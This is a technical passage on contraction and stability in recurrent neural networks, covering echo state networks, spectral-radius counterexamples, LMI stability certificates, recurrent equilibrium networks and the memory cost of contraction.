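Jaeger (2001), in *The “echo state” approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, used this argument to design networks whose recurrent weights stay fixed at random values and whose output weights alone are fitted, by linear regression. This works only if the network has what Jaeger called the echo state property: its state is a function of the past input, an "echo" of it, and does not depend on where the network started. His original forward-looking definition contained an error, which Tobias Strauss pointed out and Jaeger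 corrected in a 2010 erratum. *Re-Visiting the Echo State Property* (Yildiz, Jaeger and Kiebel, 2012) presents the corrected version, which requires a sequence δ₁, δ₂, ... that goes to zero, such that any two starting states lead to states within δ_k of each other after k steps of the same input, whatever that input is.

A contracting network with bounded states has the echo state property. The converse is false, because the property does not require the network to forget its starting state at any minimum speed. For example, the tanh neuron with w = 1 forgets its starting state under every input but does not contract.

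Jaeger also gave a test that rules out echo states. A tanh network cannot have them if the spectral radius of W is above 1 and zero is a possible input, because the state 0 is then unstable. The spectral radius is never larger than the norm and may be much smaller, so neither test settles the case of a network whose spectral radius is below 1 but whose norm is above 1. Jaeger reported from long experience that networks had echo states even when their spectral radius was only just below 1, and he concluded that the norm test is very restrictive.

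One of Jaeger's examples shows how restrictive the limit on the spectral norm is. The network has 100 neurons, sparse random weights of 0.4 and -0.4, and a spectral radius of about 0.88. We can estimate its spectral norm from the size and number of the weights as about 1.8, far above the limit. Yet after 100 steps the network had forgotten its starting state well enough for Jaeger to fit an output that turned a sine wave into half its seventh power, with a mean squared error of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ on new data.

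### Why the spectral radius is not enough

Results like this led many users to treat a spectral radius below 1 as a guarantee that a network forgets its starting state. That is true for linear networks, but for a tanh network it shows only that the state 0 attracts nearby states when there is no input.

Consider the discrete-time network x(k+1) = tanh(Wx(k) + b) with

W = [[1.5, -1.5], [1.5, -1.5]].

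Both eigenvalues of the weight matrix are zero. Without input, both neurons compute tanh(1.5(x₁ - x₂)), so they are equal after one step and zero after two, whatever their starting values.

Now apply the constant input b = (-1.5, -10). The large negative input holds neuron 2 at almost exactly -1. Through its weight of -1.5, neuron 2 then adds 1.5 to the input of neuron 1, which cancels the external -1.5. What remains is

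x₁(k+1) = tanh(1.5x₁(k)),

which settles at about 0.86 or -0.86, depending on the start. The network that forgot everything in two steps now stores one bit indefinitely.

The eigenvalues of W are zero because the negative self-weight of neuron 2 offsets the positive self-weight of neuron 1. Once neuron 2 saturates, it no longer responds to changes, and the offset disappears. The spectral radius of W describes the Jacobian DW only for the case where every slope in D is 1. An input can push any of the slopes close to 0, and with D = diag(1, 0) the Jacobian has the eigenvalue 1.5.

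The failure can also occur without input. Yildiz and colleagues give the example W = [[0, 10], [-0.012, 1.1]], which has a spectral radius of 0.977. Small states decay to zero, but from (0, 0.2) the network settles at about (0.999, 0.438), and it has a matching state with both signs reversed. Neuron 2 excites itself with weight 1.1 and drives neuron 1, which inhibits it in return. For small states, this inhibition is strong enough to make the activity decay. But neuron 1 cannot exceed 1, so it can subtract at most 0.012 from neuron 2's input, which is too little to stop self-excitation from sustaining larger states. They also found a four-neuron network with a spectral radius below 1 in which a closed orbit surrounds the origin.

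Caluwaerts, Wyffels and colleagues (2013), in *The spectral radius remains a valid indicator of the Echo state property*, tested large numbers of random networks and found that the spectral radius was misleading less often as networks grew. Their networks had no inputs or biases, so the result does not cover failures caused by the input, like the first one above. They also tested only random weights. Training can produce the kind of cancellation that makes the spectral radius misleading, so for a trained network it is at best a hint about whether the network forgets its starting state.

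When the input is never zero, a network can forget its starting state even with a spectral radius above 1, so requiring a radius below 1 is too strict. Jaeger's example is the tanh neuron with w = 2 and inputs between 3 and 4. The argument of tanh is then always at least 1, where the slope is at most 0.42, so the gap between two states shrinks to at most 0.84 of its size at each step. Yildiz and colleagues report that many applications work best with a spectral radius well above 1.

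### Measuring distance in different units

A network can contract even when ‖W‖ is large, because the distance between states may shrink under a measure other than the ordinary one. The two ReLU neurons with self-weights of 0.5 and a weight of 10 from the second to the first have a weight matrix with a spectral norm of about 10. We can count differences in the second neuron 40 times as heavily by measuring the length of (x₁, 40x₂). Starting from (0, 1), the ordinary length rises from 1 to about 10 in one step, but the weighted length falls from 40 to 22.4, 14.1 and then 9.0 over three steps. The weighted distance between any two states of this network shrinks to at most 0.64 of its previous value at each step.

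The weights also limit how much the gap can grow before it decays. The ordinary length is never more than the weighted length, which is at most 40 times the ordinary length, so after k steps the ordinary gap is at most 40 × 0.64^k times its initial size. A certificate with very unequal weights therefore does not rule out a large temporary increase in the gap.

Finding suitable weights means finding a diagonal matrix Q with positive entries such that

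Q - WᵀQW is positive definite.

A matrix W is called Schur diagonally stable if such a Q exists. Buehner and Young (2006) derived a rigorous bound for use in control in *A tighter bound for the echo state property*, and Yildiz and colleagues later proposed diagonal stability as a more convenient test.

Q must be diagonal so that the activation cannot lengthen the difference between two states. Every matrix with spectral radius below 1 shrinks all vectors in some weighted norm, but that norm may mix the components. If it gives most weight to x₁ - x₂, for example, the difference (1, 1) is short. If neuron 2 then saturates, the activation turns this difference into (1, 0), which is long. With a diagonal Q, shrinking one component always shortens the vector.

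For two neurons, Yildiz and colleagues quote an exact test that needs no search. W is Schur diagonally stable if and only if

- |det W| < 1,
- |w₁₁ + w₂₂| < 1 + det W, and
- |w₁₁ - w₂₂| < 1 - det W.

The first two conditions together mean that the spectral radius is below 1. The third is added to account for the nonlinearity. The ReLU pair passes, since 0 < 0.75. The two counterexamples fail only the third condition. One gives 3, above its limit of 1, and the other gives 1.1, above its limit of 0.88.

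Sums of absolute weights give an even simpler family of tests. The discrete-time network contracts if every row sum is below 1, because the largest difference in any component then shrinks (the infinity-norm test). It also contracts if every column sum is below 1, because the sum of the differences then shrinks (the 1-norm test). Rescaling the neurons lets both tests succeed for more networks. A suitable scaling exists exactly when the matrix of absolute values |w_ij| has spectral radius below 1, which we can check with one eigenvalue calculation. This test replaces negative weights with their absolute values, whereas the boundedness test for ReLU networks replaced them with zeros, and it proves contraction as well as boundedness.

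In continuous time, the row-sum test for the firing-rate form becomes

w_ii + Σ_{j≠i} |w_ij| < 1 for every i.

The test keeps the sign of the self-weight, so self-inhibition makes it easier to pass. If no neuron inhibits another, every network with a stable W - I passes the rescaled version of the test. Pastravanu and Voicu (2006) show that a linear system with non-negative off-diagonal entries is stable exactly when it is diagonally stable in every p-norm, including the 1-norm, the Euclidean norm and the infinity-norm. Applying this result to W - I shows that a purely excitatory network in continuous time contracts whenever all eigenvalues of W have real part below 1.

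The sum tests ignore the signs of the weights between neurons, so they can fail a network that does forget its starting state. For example, the matrix [[0.64, -0.64], [0.64, 0.64]] passes the spectral-norm test, with a norm of about 0.91, but its row sums are 1.28 and it fails the sum tests under any rescaling. Every matrix that passes the spectral-norm test or the discrete-time sum tests is also diagonally stable.

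### Using the fact that activations never decrease

The discrete-time results so far hold for any activation with slopes between -1 and 1. But tanh, sigmoid and ReLU never decrease, so their slopes lie between 0 and 1. Gokhale and colleagues use this narrower range to certify more networks.

Take two states of the continuous-time firing-rate network, and let Δ be the difference between them. The inputs to the activations then differ by s = WΔ. Let φ be the resulting difference in the outputs of f. A slope between 0 and 1 means that φ_i lies between 0 and s_i, so

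φ_i (s_i - φ_i) ≥ 0.

This inequality is the slope bound written without f. We can multiply it by any positive number q_i, called a multiplier, and add the results for all neurons.

The difference obeys dΔ/dt = -Δ + φ. We want a positive definite matrix P for which the squared length ΔᵀPΔ shrinks at least as fast as e^(-2ct), which requires

2ΔᵀP(φ - Δ) + 2cΔᵀPΔ ≤ 0

for every φ that the slope bound allows. It is enough that the left-hand side stays at or below zero after we add the non-negative quantity 2Σ_i q_i φ_i(s_i - φ_i). The sum is quadratic in Δ and φ, so we can write the condition as a matrix inequality:

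[[-2(1 - c)P, P + WᵀQ], [P + QW, -2Q]] ⪯ 0.

Q is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers, and "⪯ 0" means that the matrix on its left has no positive eigenvalues. For given W and c, the condition is linear in the unknowns P and Q, so it is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), which standard software can solve. P no longer has to be diagonal, because Q accounts for the activation acting on each neuron separately.

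A cheap special case needs no solver. Setting Q = I and P = pI for a number p > 0 reduces the condition to

‖W + pI‖² ≤ 4(1 - c)p.

The continuous-time network therefore contracts if ‖W + pI‖ < 2√p for some p. With p = 1, the condition is ‖W + I‖ < 2, which holds whenever ‖W‖ < 1.

In a network with W = [[0, -1.5], [1.5, 0]], neuron 1 excites neuron 2 and neuron 2 inhibits neuron 1. W fails all the earlier tests because its spectral norm and spectral radius are both 1.5. But ‖W + pI‖² = p² + 2.25, so setting p = 1.5 gives the condition 4.5 ≤ 6(1 - c), which holds for c up to 0.25. In continuous time, all trajectories under the same input therefore approach each other at least as fast as e^(-0.25t). This rate is exact for ordinary distance, because a difference in the worst direction shrinks no faster when one neuron has slope 1 and the other is saturated.

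In discrete time, with tanh and no input, the same weights take almost every starting state to a cycle of four states, (0.86, 0.86), (-0.86, 0.86), (-0.86, -0.86) and (0.86, -0.86). No correct discrete-time test could therefore certify that this network forgets its starting state.

Let the weights be w and -w. The condition holds for every w below 2, with rate 1 - w/2. At w = 4, Gokhale and colleagues prove that no fixed matrix P works, although the network still converges to zero when it has no input. The test is not too strict here, because an input that changes over time can stop the network from forgetting its starting state. Suppose the input saturates neuron 1 and neuron 2 in turn, each for 0.8 relaxation times, while keeping the other neuron at slope 1. The gap between two nearby trajectories then grows by a factor of about 1.6 in each full cycle.

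### How the eight conditions fit together

Gokhale and colleagues derive eight conditions like this one, one for each combination of network form (firing-rate or Hopfield), time (discrete or continuous) and slope range ([-1, 1] or [0, 1]). W satisfies a firing-rate condition exactly when its transpose Wᵀ satisfies the corresponding Hopfield condition, so there are only four conditions to compare.

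Passing some of these tests implies passing others. A matrix that passes the test for slopes in [-1, 1] also passes the one for slopes in [0, 1], and a matrix that passes in discrete time with factor ρ also passes in continuous time with rate (1 - ρ²)/2. The argument given for the spectral norm yields a faster rate, 1 - ρ, in the same weighted distance.

For slopes in [-1, 1], the discrete-time condition is the same as Schur diagonal stability. So is the continuous-time one, although it looks different. Eliminating φ turns it into

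WᵀQW ⪯ 2(1 - c)P - PQ⁻¹P,

and completing the square shows that the right-hand side is at most (1 - c)²Q for any P. The four conditions thus form a ladder with three rungs: diagonal stability accepts the fewest matrices, the discrete-time condition for slopes in [0, 1] accepts more, and the continuous-time condition for slopes in [0, 1] accepts the most.

The table shows the range over which each test works for three kinds of weights. The first column is for the pair with weights w and -w. The second is for the family a[[1, -1], [1, -1]], which gave the counterexample at a = 1.5. The third is for a large network of N neurons with independent Gaussian weights of strength g.

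| Test | Pair: passes for w below | Counterexample family: passes for a below | Random weights: passes for g below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled row or column sums, discrete time | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25/√N |
| Spectral norm | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Schur diagonal stability | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LMI, slopes in [0, 1], discrete time | 1 | 1 | at least 0.5 |
| LMI, slopes in [0, 1], continuous time | 2 | 1 | between 0.65 and 0.71 |

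The LMIs are exact in the second column. For any a above 1, an input that saturates neuron 2 leaves neuron 1 with a self-weight above 1, so neuron 1 can hold either of two states. All the matrices in this column have spectral radius 0, including those that fail.

The third column shows how conservative the tests are on matrices with no special structure. The spectral norm of a large random matrix is about 2g, so the norm test passes only below g = 0.5, half the value at which activity starts to sustain itself without input (g = 1). The sum tests are much more conservative because row sums grow with the square root of the number of neurons. For 1,000 neurons, they pass only below about g = 0.04.

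Using diagonal weights to count some neurons more heavily than others gains almost nothing in large random networks, because the directions that W stretches most involve all neurons about equally. The continuous-time LMI works at larger g, and its special case ‖W + I‖ < 2 already holds up to about g = 0.65. Gokhale and colleagues show that any matrix passing the LMI must satisfy QW + WᵀQ ≺ 2Q for some diagonal Q. Large random matrices violate this condition above about g = 0.71, so they fail the LMI there too.

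Better tests could not close all of the remaining distance to g = 1, because a certificate has to cover every possible input, including one that saturates exactly the neurons whose loss most harms stability. The transition at g = 1 applies to networks that receive no input.

### Symmetric weights

If W is symmetric, its eigenvalues alone determine whether the network forgets its starting state, and no search is needed. In discrete time, the spectral norm of W equals its spectral radius, so the norm test is exact except when both equal 1. Any network whose eigenvalues all lie between -1 and 1 passes the test and therefore forgets its starting state. If any eigenvalue has absolute value above 1, the zero state of a tanh network without input is unstable.

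In continuous time, whether the network contracts depends only on its largest eigenvalue, α. It contracts if α < 1. The rate is 1 - α, or 1 if no eigenvalue is positive. Centorrino, Gokhale and colleagues proved this in 2023, and the LMI gives the same condition and rates. No test can improve on this result, because near the zero state a tanh network without input decays at exactly the rate 1 - α along the eigenvector for α.

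A network of ten neurons that inhibit each other with weight -0.5 has a weight matrix with eigenvalues 0.5 (nine times) and -4.5. Its spectral norm and absolute row sums are all 4.5, so the network fails the simple tests by a wide margin. It still contracts at the rate 0.5 in continuous time, but in discrete time the ten neurons would switch on and off together.

A continuous-time symmetric network with α < 1 therefore settles to a single state for each constant input, whatever state it starts in, so it cannot serve as a memory.

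### After a failed test

A failed test is inconclusive, because the network may have several attractors, like the tanh neuron with w = 2, or may still contract, like the inhibitory network above. Earlier work gives other sufficient conditions, including those in *Stability of asymmetric Hopfield networks* (Chen and Amari, 2001) for a unique and stable fixed point, but failing them is also inconclusive.

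The saturation argument suggests how to find an input under which a network does not contract. Suppose we delete some of the neurons and the matrix of weights among the rest has an eigenvalue with absolute value above 1 (in discrete time) or real part above 1 (in continuous time). Then some constant input saturates the deleted neurons and leaves an unstable fixed point. A single self-weight above 1 is therefore enough to show that the network fails to contract under some input. Both counterexamples to the spectral-radius test have such a self-weight. A network of n neurons has 2ⁿ - 1 of these weight matrices, counting the full one, so in a large network we can check single neurons and pairs but not every subset.

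The damaging input may be one that the network will never receive. It then makes sense to use slope bounds that hold only for the states and inputs that actually occur, as in Jaeger's example of a neuron with inputs between 3 and 4. Yin, De Persis and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network based control of unknown nonlinear systems via contraction analysis*, use this idea to derive an LMI for continuous-time networks. With smaller slope bounds, networks with larger weights can pass the test. However, the theorem assumes that trajectories never leave the region where the bounds hold, so one must show this separately.

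### What the LMI costs

Gokhale and colleagues point out that directly checking contraction in a given weighted norm takes 2ⁿ matrix inequalities, one for each combination of slopes 0 and 1, or about 10³⁰ for 100 neurons. The LMI replaces them with a single inequality on a 2n × 2n matrix, which a solver handles in polynomial time.

The test can be slow even though it runs in polynomial time. For n neurons, the unknowns are the n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries of P and the n entries of Q, a total of 5,150 for 100 neurons and 501,500 for 1,000. A general-purpose interior-point solver typically stores a dense table with one row and one column per unknown, which takes about 0.2 gigabytes for 100 neurons and 2 terabytes for 1,000. Doubling the number of neurons multiplies the main computation by about 64. Finding the best rate c requires several runs, because c multiplies P and the problem is linear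 only when c is fixed.

Diagonal stability has only n unknowns, and the test ‖W + pI‖ < 2√p has one, so both remain practical for larger networks. It is reasonable to compute the norm first, then try a range of values of p if the network runs in continuous time, and call the solver only if these fail. The solver's P and Q contain rounding errors, which can make the stability condition appear to hold when it does not. Substituting them back and checking that the largest eigenvalue is negative by a clear margin guards against this, and takes one more eigenvalue calculation.

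## Training a network under a stability constraint

A gradient step lowers the training loss without regard to stability, so a network that passes a stability test before the step can fail it afterwards. To prevent this, we can penalise instability in the loss, correct the weights after every step, or compute the weights from other parameters with a formula that only produces stable networks.

### Penalty, projection and parameterisation

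A penalty is the easiest constraint to add. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses one for looped language models, which send their internal state through the same block of layers several times before they predict the next word. The loss is a weighted sum of the usual prediction loss and a term for the estimated spectral radius of the Jacobian from one pass to the next. The number of passes varies at random during training, so the penalty applies at many stages. But it applies only to states that occur in training, and training can leave some instability if this improves the predictions enough. A penalty therefore doesn't guarantee stability, and the trained network still needs a stability test.

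After each gradient step, projection replaces the weights with the nearest ones that satisfy the stability condition. In *Stable Recurrent Models*, Miller and Hardt (2018) computed the singular values of W after every step and reduced any that had reached 1 to just below it. A diagonal W with entries 1.3 and 0.4 would then have entries of, say, 0.99 and 0.4. Computing the singular values takes about n³ operations for n neurons, which is practical for a few hundred neurons. If the condition is one of the LMIs from the previous section, each correction requires solving a semidefinite program, and training may need tens of thousands of corrections.

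The projection is also harder if the permitted set isn't convex, and the set of matrices with spectral radius below 1 isn't. Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021), in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, give the example of [[0.5, 2], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [2, 0.5]], which both have spectral radius 0.5 but whose average has spectral radius 1.25. The matrices with spectral norm below 1 do form a convex set.

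A parameterisation satisfies the stability constraint automatically, so the weights never need correcting. For a single neuron, we could set w = tanh(θ) and train θ. The size of w is then always less than 1, so any optimiser can change θ freely. It is hard to find a formula for whole matrices that does not exclude too many stable networks.

Gokhale and colleagues found one that leaves out none of the matrices that pass their continuous-time LMI with rate c:

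W = 2√(1 - c) diag(e^d) S VᵀV - diag(e^(2d)) (VᵀV)².

Here d is any vector, V is any invertible matrix, and S is any matrix with spectral norm at most 1. We can compute S from an unconstrained matrix X as X(I + XᵀX)^(-1/2). For one neuron, the formula reduces to w = 2√(1 - c) sq - q², where q is positive and s is between -1 and 1. The largest value of w is 1 - c, and w can take every value below that, so the formula covers exactly the self-weights that allow the rate c.

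The formula was tested in an image classifier whose output is the fixed point of a contracting network. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the classifier reached 78.3% accuracy with 134,000 parameters, compared with 74.0% for an earlier fixed-point design with 172,000. Its weights also depend on the image, so the larger set of permitted matrices may explain only part of the gain.

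### How a recurrent equilibrium network works

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, developed a parameterisation for a broader class of discrete-time networks. A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) connects a linear system to a layer of neurons:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bw(k) + input and bias terms
w(k) = f(Cx(k) + Dw(k) + input and bias terms)

The vector w holds the neurons' outputs, and the network's output is a linear function of x, w and the input. The number of state components can differ from the number of neurons. When B = 0, the state follows a linear system, and RENs can represent every stable linear system.

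The second equation is implicit, because w appears on both sides. If D is zero, the neurons form an ordinary hidden layer. If D has nonzero entries only below the diagonal, each neuron depends only on earlier ones, and we can compute them one after another. This acyclic case includes deep feedforward networks. Otherwise a solver has to find w at every time step, and there may be no solution or more than one. For example, a single ReLU neuron with D = 2 must satisfy w = ReLU(2w + s). This equation has two solutions, 0 and 1, when s = -1 and no solution when s = 1. There is exactly one solution for every s if 2Q - QD - DᵀQ is positive definite for some diagonal matrix Q with positive entries. For one neuron, this condition is D < 1.

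The contraction condition comes from the same argument as the LMIs in the previous section, with a matrix P that defines the distance and the multipliers in Q:

[[P, -CᵀQ], [-QC, 2Q - QD - DᵀQ]] - [A B]ᵀ P [A B] ≻ 0,

where "≻ 0" means positive definite. During training A, B, C, D, P and Q are all unknown, and the condition multiplies them with each other, so it is not linear in the unknowns.

The way out is to make some of the products themselves the parameters. Write the linear part as Ex(k+1) = Fx(k) + Gw(k) + ..., and set C̃ = QC and D̃ = QD. The network contracts if some positive definite S satisfies

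[[E + Eᵀ - S, -C̃ᵀ, Fᵀ], [-C̃, 2Q - D̃ - D̃ᵀ, Gᵀ], [F, G, S]] ≻ 0.

Every unknown now appears linearly. The matrix P of the original condition is EᵀS⁻¹E, which is never smaller than E + Eᵀ - S.

The final step removes the constraint altogether. Any matrix of the form H = XᵀX + εI with ε > 0 is positive definite, so we can let X be free and read the network off the blocks of H:

1. Divide H into three rows and three columns of blocks, like the matrix above.
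2. Set S = H₃₃, F = H₃₁, G = H₃₂ and C̃ = -H₂₁.
3. Set E = ½(H₁₁ + H₃₃ + Y - Yᵀ), where Y is another free matrix.
4. For an acyclic network, take 2Q from the diagonal of H₂₂ and D̃ from the entries below the diagonal, with their signs reversed.
5. Recover the weights as A = E⁻¹F, B = E⁻¹G, C = Q⁻¹C̃ and D = Q⁻¹D̃.

The input weights, output weights and biases do not affect contraction and stay free.

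Take one state component, one neuron and X = [[2, -1, 1], [0, 1, 2], [0, 0, 1]]. Ignoring the small ε, H is [[4, -2, 2], [-2, 2, 1], [2, 1, 6]]. This gives S = 6, F = 2, G = 1, C̃ = 2, E = 5 and Q = 1, and the network without input is

x(k+1) = 0.4x(k) + 0.2f(2x(k)).

The network's slope lies between 0.4 and 0.8. If a large gradient step changes the top-right entry of X from 1 to 10, the network becomes x(k+1) = 0.37x(k) - 0.15f(2x(k)), with slopes between 0.07 and 0.37. It still contracts, as it would for any other X.

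Revay and colleagues extend the construction to networks with a prescribed limit γ on sensitivity. If two input sequences differ, the outputs differ by at most γ times as much, with both differences measured as the root of the summed squares.

### Benchmarks

Revay and colleagues' main test uses vibration measurements from an F-16 fighter jet on the ground. A shaker on one wing excites the aircraft, and the model has to predict the signals of three accelerometers from the shaker's input. The data consist of seven experiments with 73,728 samples each, four for training and three for testing. The researchers compared a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and the RENs, all with about 118,000 parameters. To estimate each network's sensitivity, they used gradient ascent to search for pairs of inputs whose outputs differed as much as possible, which gives a lower bound on the true sensitivity.

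| Sensitivity limit on the acyclic REN | Largest sensitivity found | Test error, relative to the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| none, contraction only | 91.0 | 16.2% |

The contracting REN without a sensitivity limit had a slightly lower error than the LSTM, so contraction did not reduce accuracy on this task, but a strict sensitivity limit nearly doubled the error. In one example, a small perturbation of the input produced a change 980 times as large in the plain network's output and 290 times as large in the LSTM's. On a second benchmark, an electronic circuit, each model had about 42,000 parameters, and the REN was typically about 1% as sensitive as the plain network.

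RENs with a full D need a solver at every step but did no better than acyclic ones, so there is little reason to use the solver. In *R2DN*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025) remove the implicit layer. They connect a linear system to a feedforward network that cannot amplify differences between its inputs, and report performance similar to that of RENs, with training and inference up to ten times faster.

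The initial state of a vibrating structure gradually stops affecting its motion, so a contracting model suits it. A contracting model also suits an observer, a system that estimates a hidden state from measurements. Revay and colleagues trained a REN to estimate a reacting and diffusing quantity at 51 points along a line from a single sensor in the middle. The REN's estimate quickly converged to the true state from a wrong initial guess, whereas a simulation of the process from the same guess, without the sensor, did not.

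### Making a trained REN smaller

A large REN may be too slow for a small onboard computer, and deleting state components can destroy its certificate. Shakib (2025), in *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation*, shows how to keep it. Choose a matrix V with as many columns as the smaller state should have, replace x by Vx̂, and replace the matrix A by

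(VᵀPV)⁻¹ VᵀPAV,

with B and the input terms treated in the same way. P is the matrix that certified the original network. Each step of the small network is then a step of the large one followed by a projection onto the columns of V. This projection is orthogonal in the distance that P defines, so it never lengthens a difference, and the small network contracts at the same guaranteed rate. A sensitivity limit carries over as well.

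The guarantee holds for every V of full rank, so V can be chosen solely to make the small network accurate. Shakib's algorithm adjusts V step by step to make the linear parts of the two networks respond more alike. It may not converge, but the guarantee still holds if one stops it at any point.

Shakib tested the method on a REN with 100 state components and 100 neurons, which he reduced to between 1 and 50 components. The reduced networks' responses typically differed from the original's by a few percent. With ten components left, the main weight matrix shrinks from 201 × 201 to 111 × 111, but 10,000 of its remaining 12,321 entries connect the neurons to each other, and the method does not reduce those. The test network had random weights, and a trained one may use its state components more fully, leaving less to remove.

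### Other constrained networks

Miller and Hardt also give conditions under which an LSTM contracts over a block of steps. If the forget gate never exceeds 0.9, these conditions require the absolute recurrent weights into each unit to sum to less than 0.1 for the input and output gates, at most 0.025 for the candidate value, and less than 0.01 for the forget gate. Dividing each row of the recurrent weight matrices by a suitable number after every gradient step enforces these limits. Recurrent weights this small leave the cells almost independent of each other.

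Orthogonal recurrences are instead designed to preserve differences between states. An orthogonal W has all its singular values equal to 1, so a linear network neither shrinks nor amplifies these differences. Setting W = (I - K)(I + K)⁻¹, where K is antisymmetric, gives such a matrix. With tanh, the difference between two states cannot grow, but it is not guaranteed to shrink at any minimum rate.

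Antisymmetric recurrences serve the same aim in continuous time, with dx/dt = f(Kx + b) and no decay term. The Jacobian then has purely imaginary eigenvalues wherever the slope of f is positive. In a simulation with discrete steps, however, small differences grow. With an eigenvalue of i and a step of 0.1, each step multiplies a small difference by |1 + 0.1i| ≈ 1.005, which compounds to a factor of about 145 over 1,000 steps. Designers therefore subtract a small multiple of the identity from K. In this example, a multiple slightly above 0.05 is enough if the Jacobian is constant, but proving stability takes a further argument if the Jacobian changes along the trajectory.

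"RNNs of RNNs", by Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine, proposes building larger networks from contracting subnetworks. Suppose two subnetworks contract in continuous time in the distances given by P₁ and P₂. We add Gx₂ to the first equation and -P₂⁻¹GᵀP₁x₁ to the second. The rate of change of the total squared distance between two trajectories, Δ₁ᵀP₁Δ₁ + Δ₂ᵀP₂Δ₂, then gains two terms, which cancel for every G. We can therefore train G freely, and the pair contracts at the slower of the two original rates.

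### What contraction costs in memory

If a network contracts by a factor of 0.9 per step, only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5% of a difference between two states remains after 50 steps. If such a network receives "left" or "right" at the start and the same inputs from then on, the two possible states eventually become too close for a read-out with limited precision to distinguish. For the same reason, a contracting network cannot determine whether a long sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. The neuron with w = 2 can keep the left-or-right choice forever, but it has two attractors and so cannot contract.

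Gradients shrink as well, because the derivative of the current state with respect to the state 50 steps ago is also at most 0.5%. Training therefore gets little information about long-range dependencies. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) names vanishing gradients as the most notable reason recurrent networks remember less in practice than they could in theory.

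The 0.5% refers to the distance in which the network contracts. In ordinary distance, a contracting network can hold a value perfectly for a fixed time. For example, in a chain of 50 linear units that each pass their value to the next, an input to the first unit reaches the last one unchanged after 49 steps and then disappears. The chain contracts by a factor of 0.9 per step in a distance that gives each unit 0.9 times the weight of the one before, so the first unit counts about 175 times as much as the last. A contracting network can thus remember for a time chosen in advance, but this requires more units or more amplification.

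Amplification also acts on noise. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, study stable linear networks that receive a pulse and must reproduce its size after a delay τ. Let x(t) be the state after a pulse of size 1, and let q(t) say how strongly a disturbance of each component at time t would change the output at time τ. The product qᵀx equals 1 throughout the delay, because the undisturbed dynamics must turn x(t) into the correct output. Integrating and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

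(total squared activity) × (total squared sensitivity to noise) ≥ τ².

A network that is quiet during the delay must therefore be sensitive to noise. The inequality is no longer exact for tanh networks, but Qian and Pehlevan found a similar trade-off in simulations. Networks trained to keep their weights small stored one of two stimuli in separate stable fixed points. A strong enough penalty on activity removed these fixed points, and the networks relied instead on a timed burst of activity, which made them more vulnerable to noise. Forcing a network to contract also rules out separate stable fixed points, so contraction may well be the wrong constraint for a network that must hold a memory for a long time despite noise.

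### Can a feedforward network replace a stable one?

Miller and Hardt drew a stronger conclusion from forgetting. If old inputs no longer matter, a network that sees only the last k inputs should do as well as a recurrent one. Their proof compares the recurrent network with a copy that starts from zero k steps ago. Let λ < 1 be the contraction factor, let inputs have size at most B, and let L limit how strongly one input affects the state. The two states differ by at most LB/(1 - λ) at the start of the window, and by λᵏ times that at the end. With L = B = 1 and a permitted error of 0.01, this gives:

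| Contraction factor | Steps until 1% of a difference is left | Window that is long enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 11,508 |

The copy with the window is a feedforward network with k layers that share their weights. The theorem therefore shows that a feedforward replacement exists, but the replacement may not take less computation to run.

Miller and Hardt also prove that gradient descent leads both versions to nearly the same weights. The proof requires a learning rate that falls as 1/t, and they found stable systems that violate the bound when the rate falls more slowly. The bound also contains a constant that grows like (1 - λ)⁻³. With λ = 0.9, 100,000 training steps and all the unspecified constants set to 1, the window would have to be longer than 100,000 inputs. For training real networks, I find this result much weaker than the one for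 a network with fixed weights.

In the experiments, single-layer networks were tuned without the constraint and then retrained under it with all other settings unchanged. For every measure except the F1 score, lower is better.

| Task | Plain network: unconstrained / stable | LSTM: unconstrained / stable |
|---|---|---|
| Chorales by Bach (negative log-likelihood) | 8.9 / 8.9 | 8.5 / 8.5 |
| Labelling words in flight queries (F1) | 94.7 / 94.7 | 95.1 / 94.6 |
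| Predicting words (perplexity) | 146.7 / 143.5 | 95.7 / 113.2 |
| Predicting characters (bits per character) | 1.8 / 1.9 | 1.4 / 1.9 |

The stability constraint barely reduced the plain networks' performance, but it clearly reduced the LSTMs' performance on both language tasks. On the character task, the stable LSTM did no better than the stable plain network. Language may need memory that a contracting network lacks, or the LSTM stability conditions may be too strict, as Miller and Hardt suspected. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, and they were run when standard models were much smaller.

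### Stability constraints in recent sequence models

Many newer models use a looser stability constraint. State-space layers often compute each entry of a diagonal state matrix as exp(-Δe^a), where Δ is positive and a can be any real number. The entry always lies between 0 and 1, so the state cannot grow without input, but training can move the entry as close to 1 as needed. At 0.999, 37% of a value remains in the state after 1,000 steps. The layer's memory therefore has no fixed limit, and the window in Miller and Hardt's theorem can become arbitrarily long.

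Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, apply this formula to looped language models. They write one pass through the loop as

h(k+1) = Ah(k) + Be + R(h(k), e),

where e is the encoded text and R contains the attention and other nonlinear layers. In earlier designs A was either the identity or unconstrained, and the runs that diverged had learned a spectral radius of at least 1. Of five learning rates between 0.0002 and 0.001, the unconstrained model converged only at the lowest, a version with extra normalisation at the two lowest, and Parcae at all five. Its perplexity was up to 6.3% lower than that of earlier looped models.

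A training run of a model with 140 million parameters diverged without the constraint. With it, the validation loss was 2.97 after eight passes but still 8.99 after one. Two further changes, varying the number of passes within each batch and normalising e, lowered these losses to 2.95 and 3.28, respectively.

These results are consistent with a stability constraint limiting a network's memory. Each step of the loop is another pass through the same text, e enters again at every pass, and attention gives access to earlier words. The starting state is random noise, so the model loses nothing by forgetting it.

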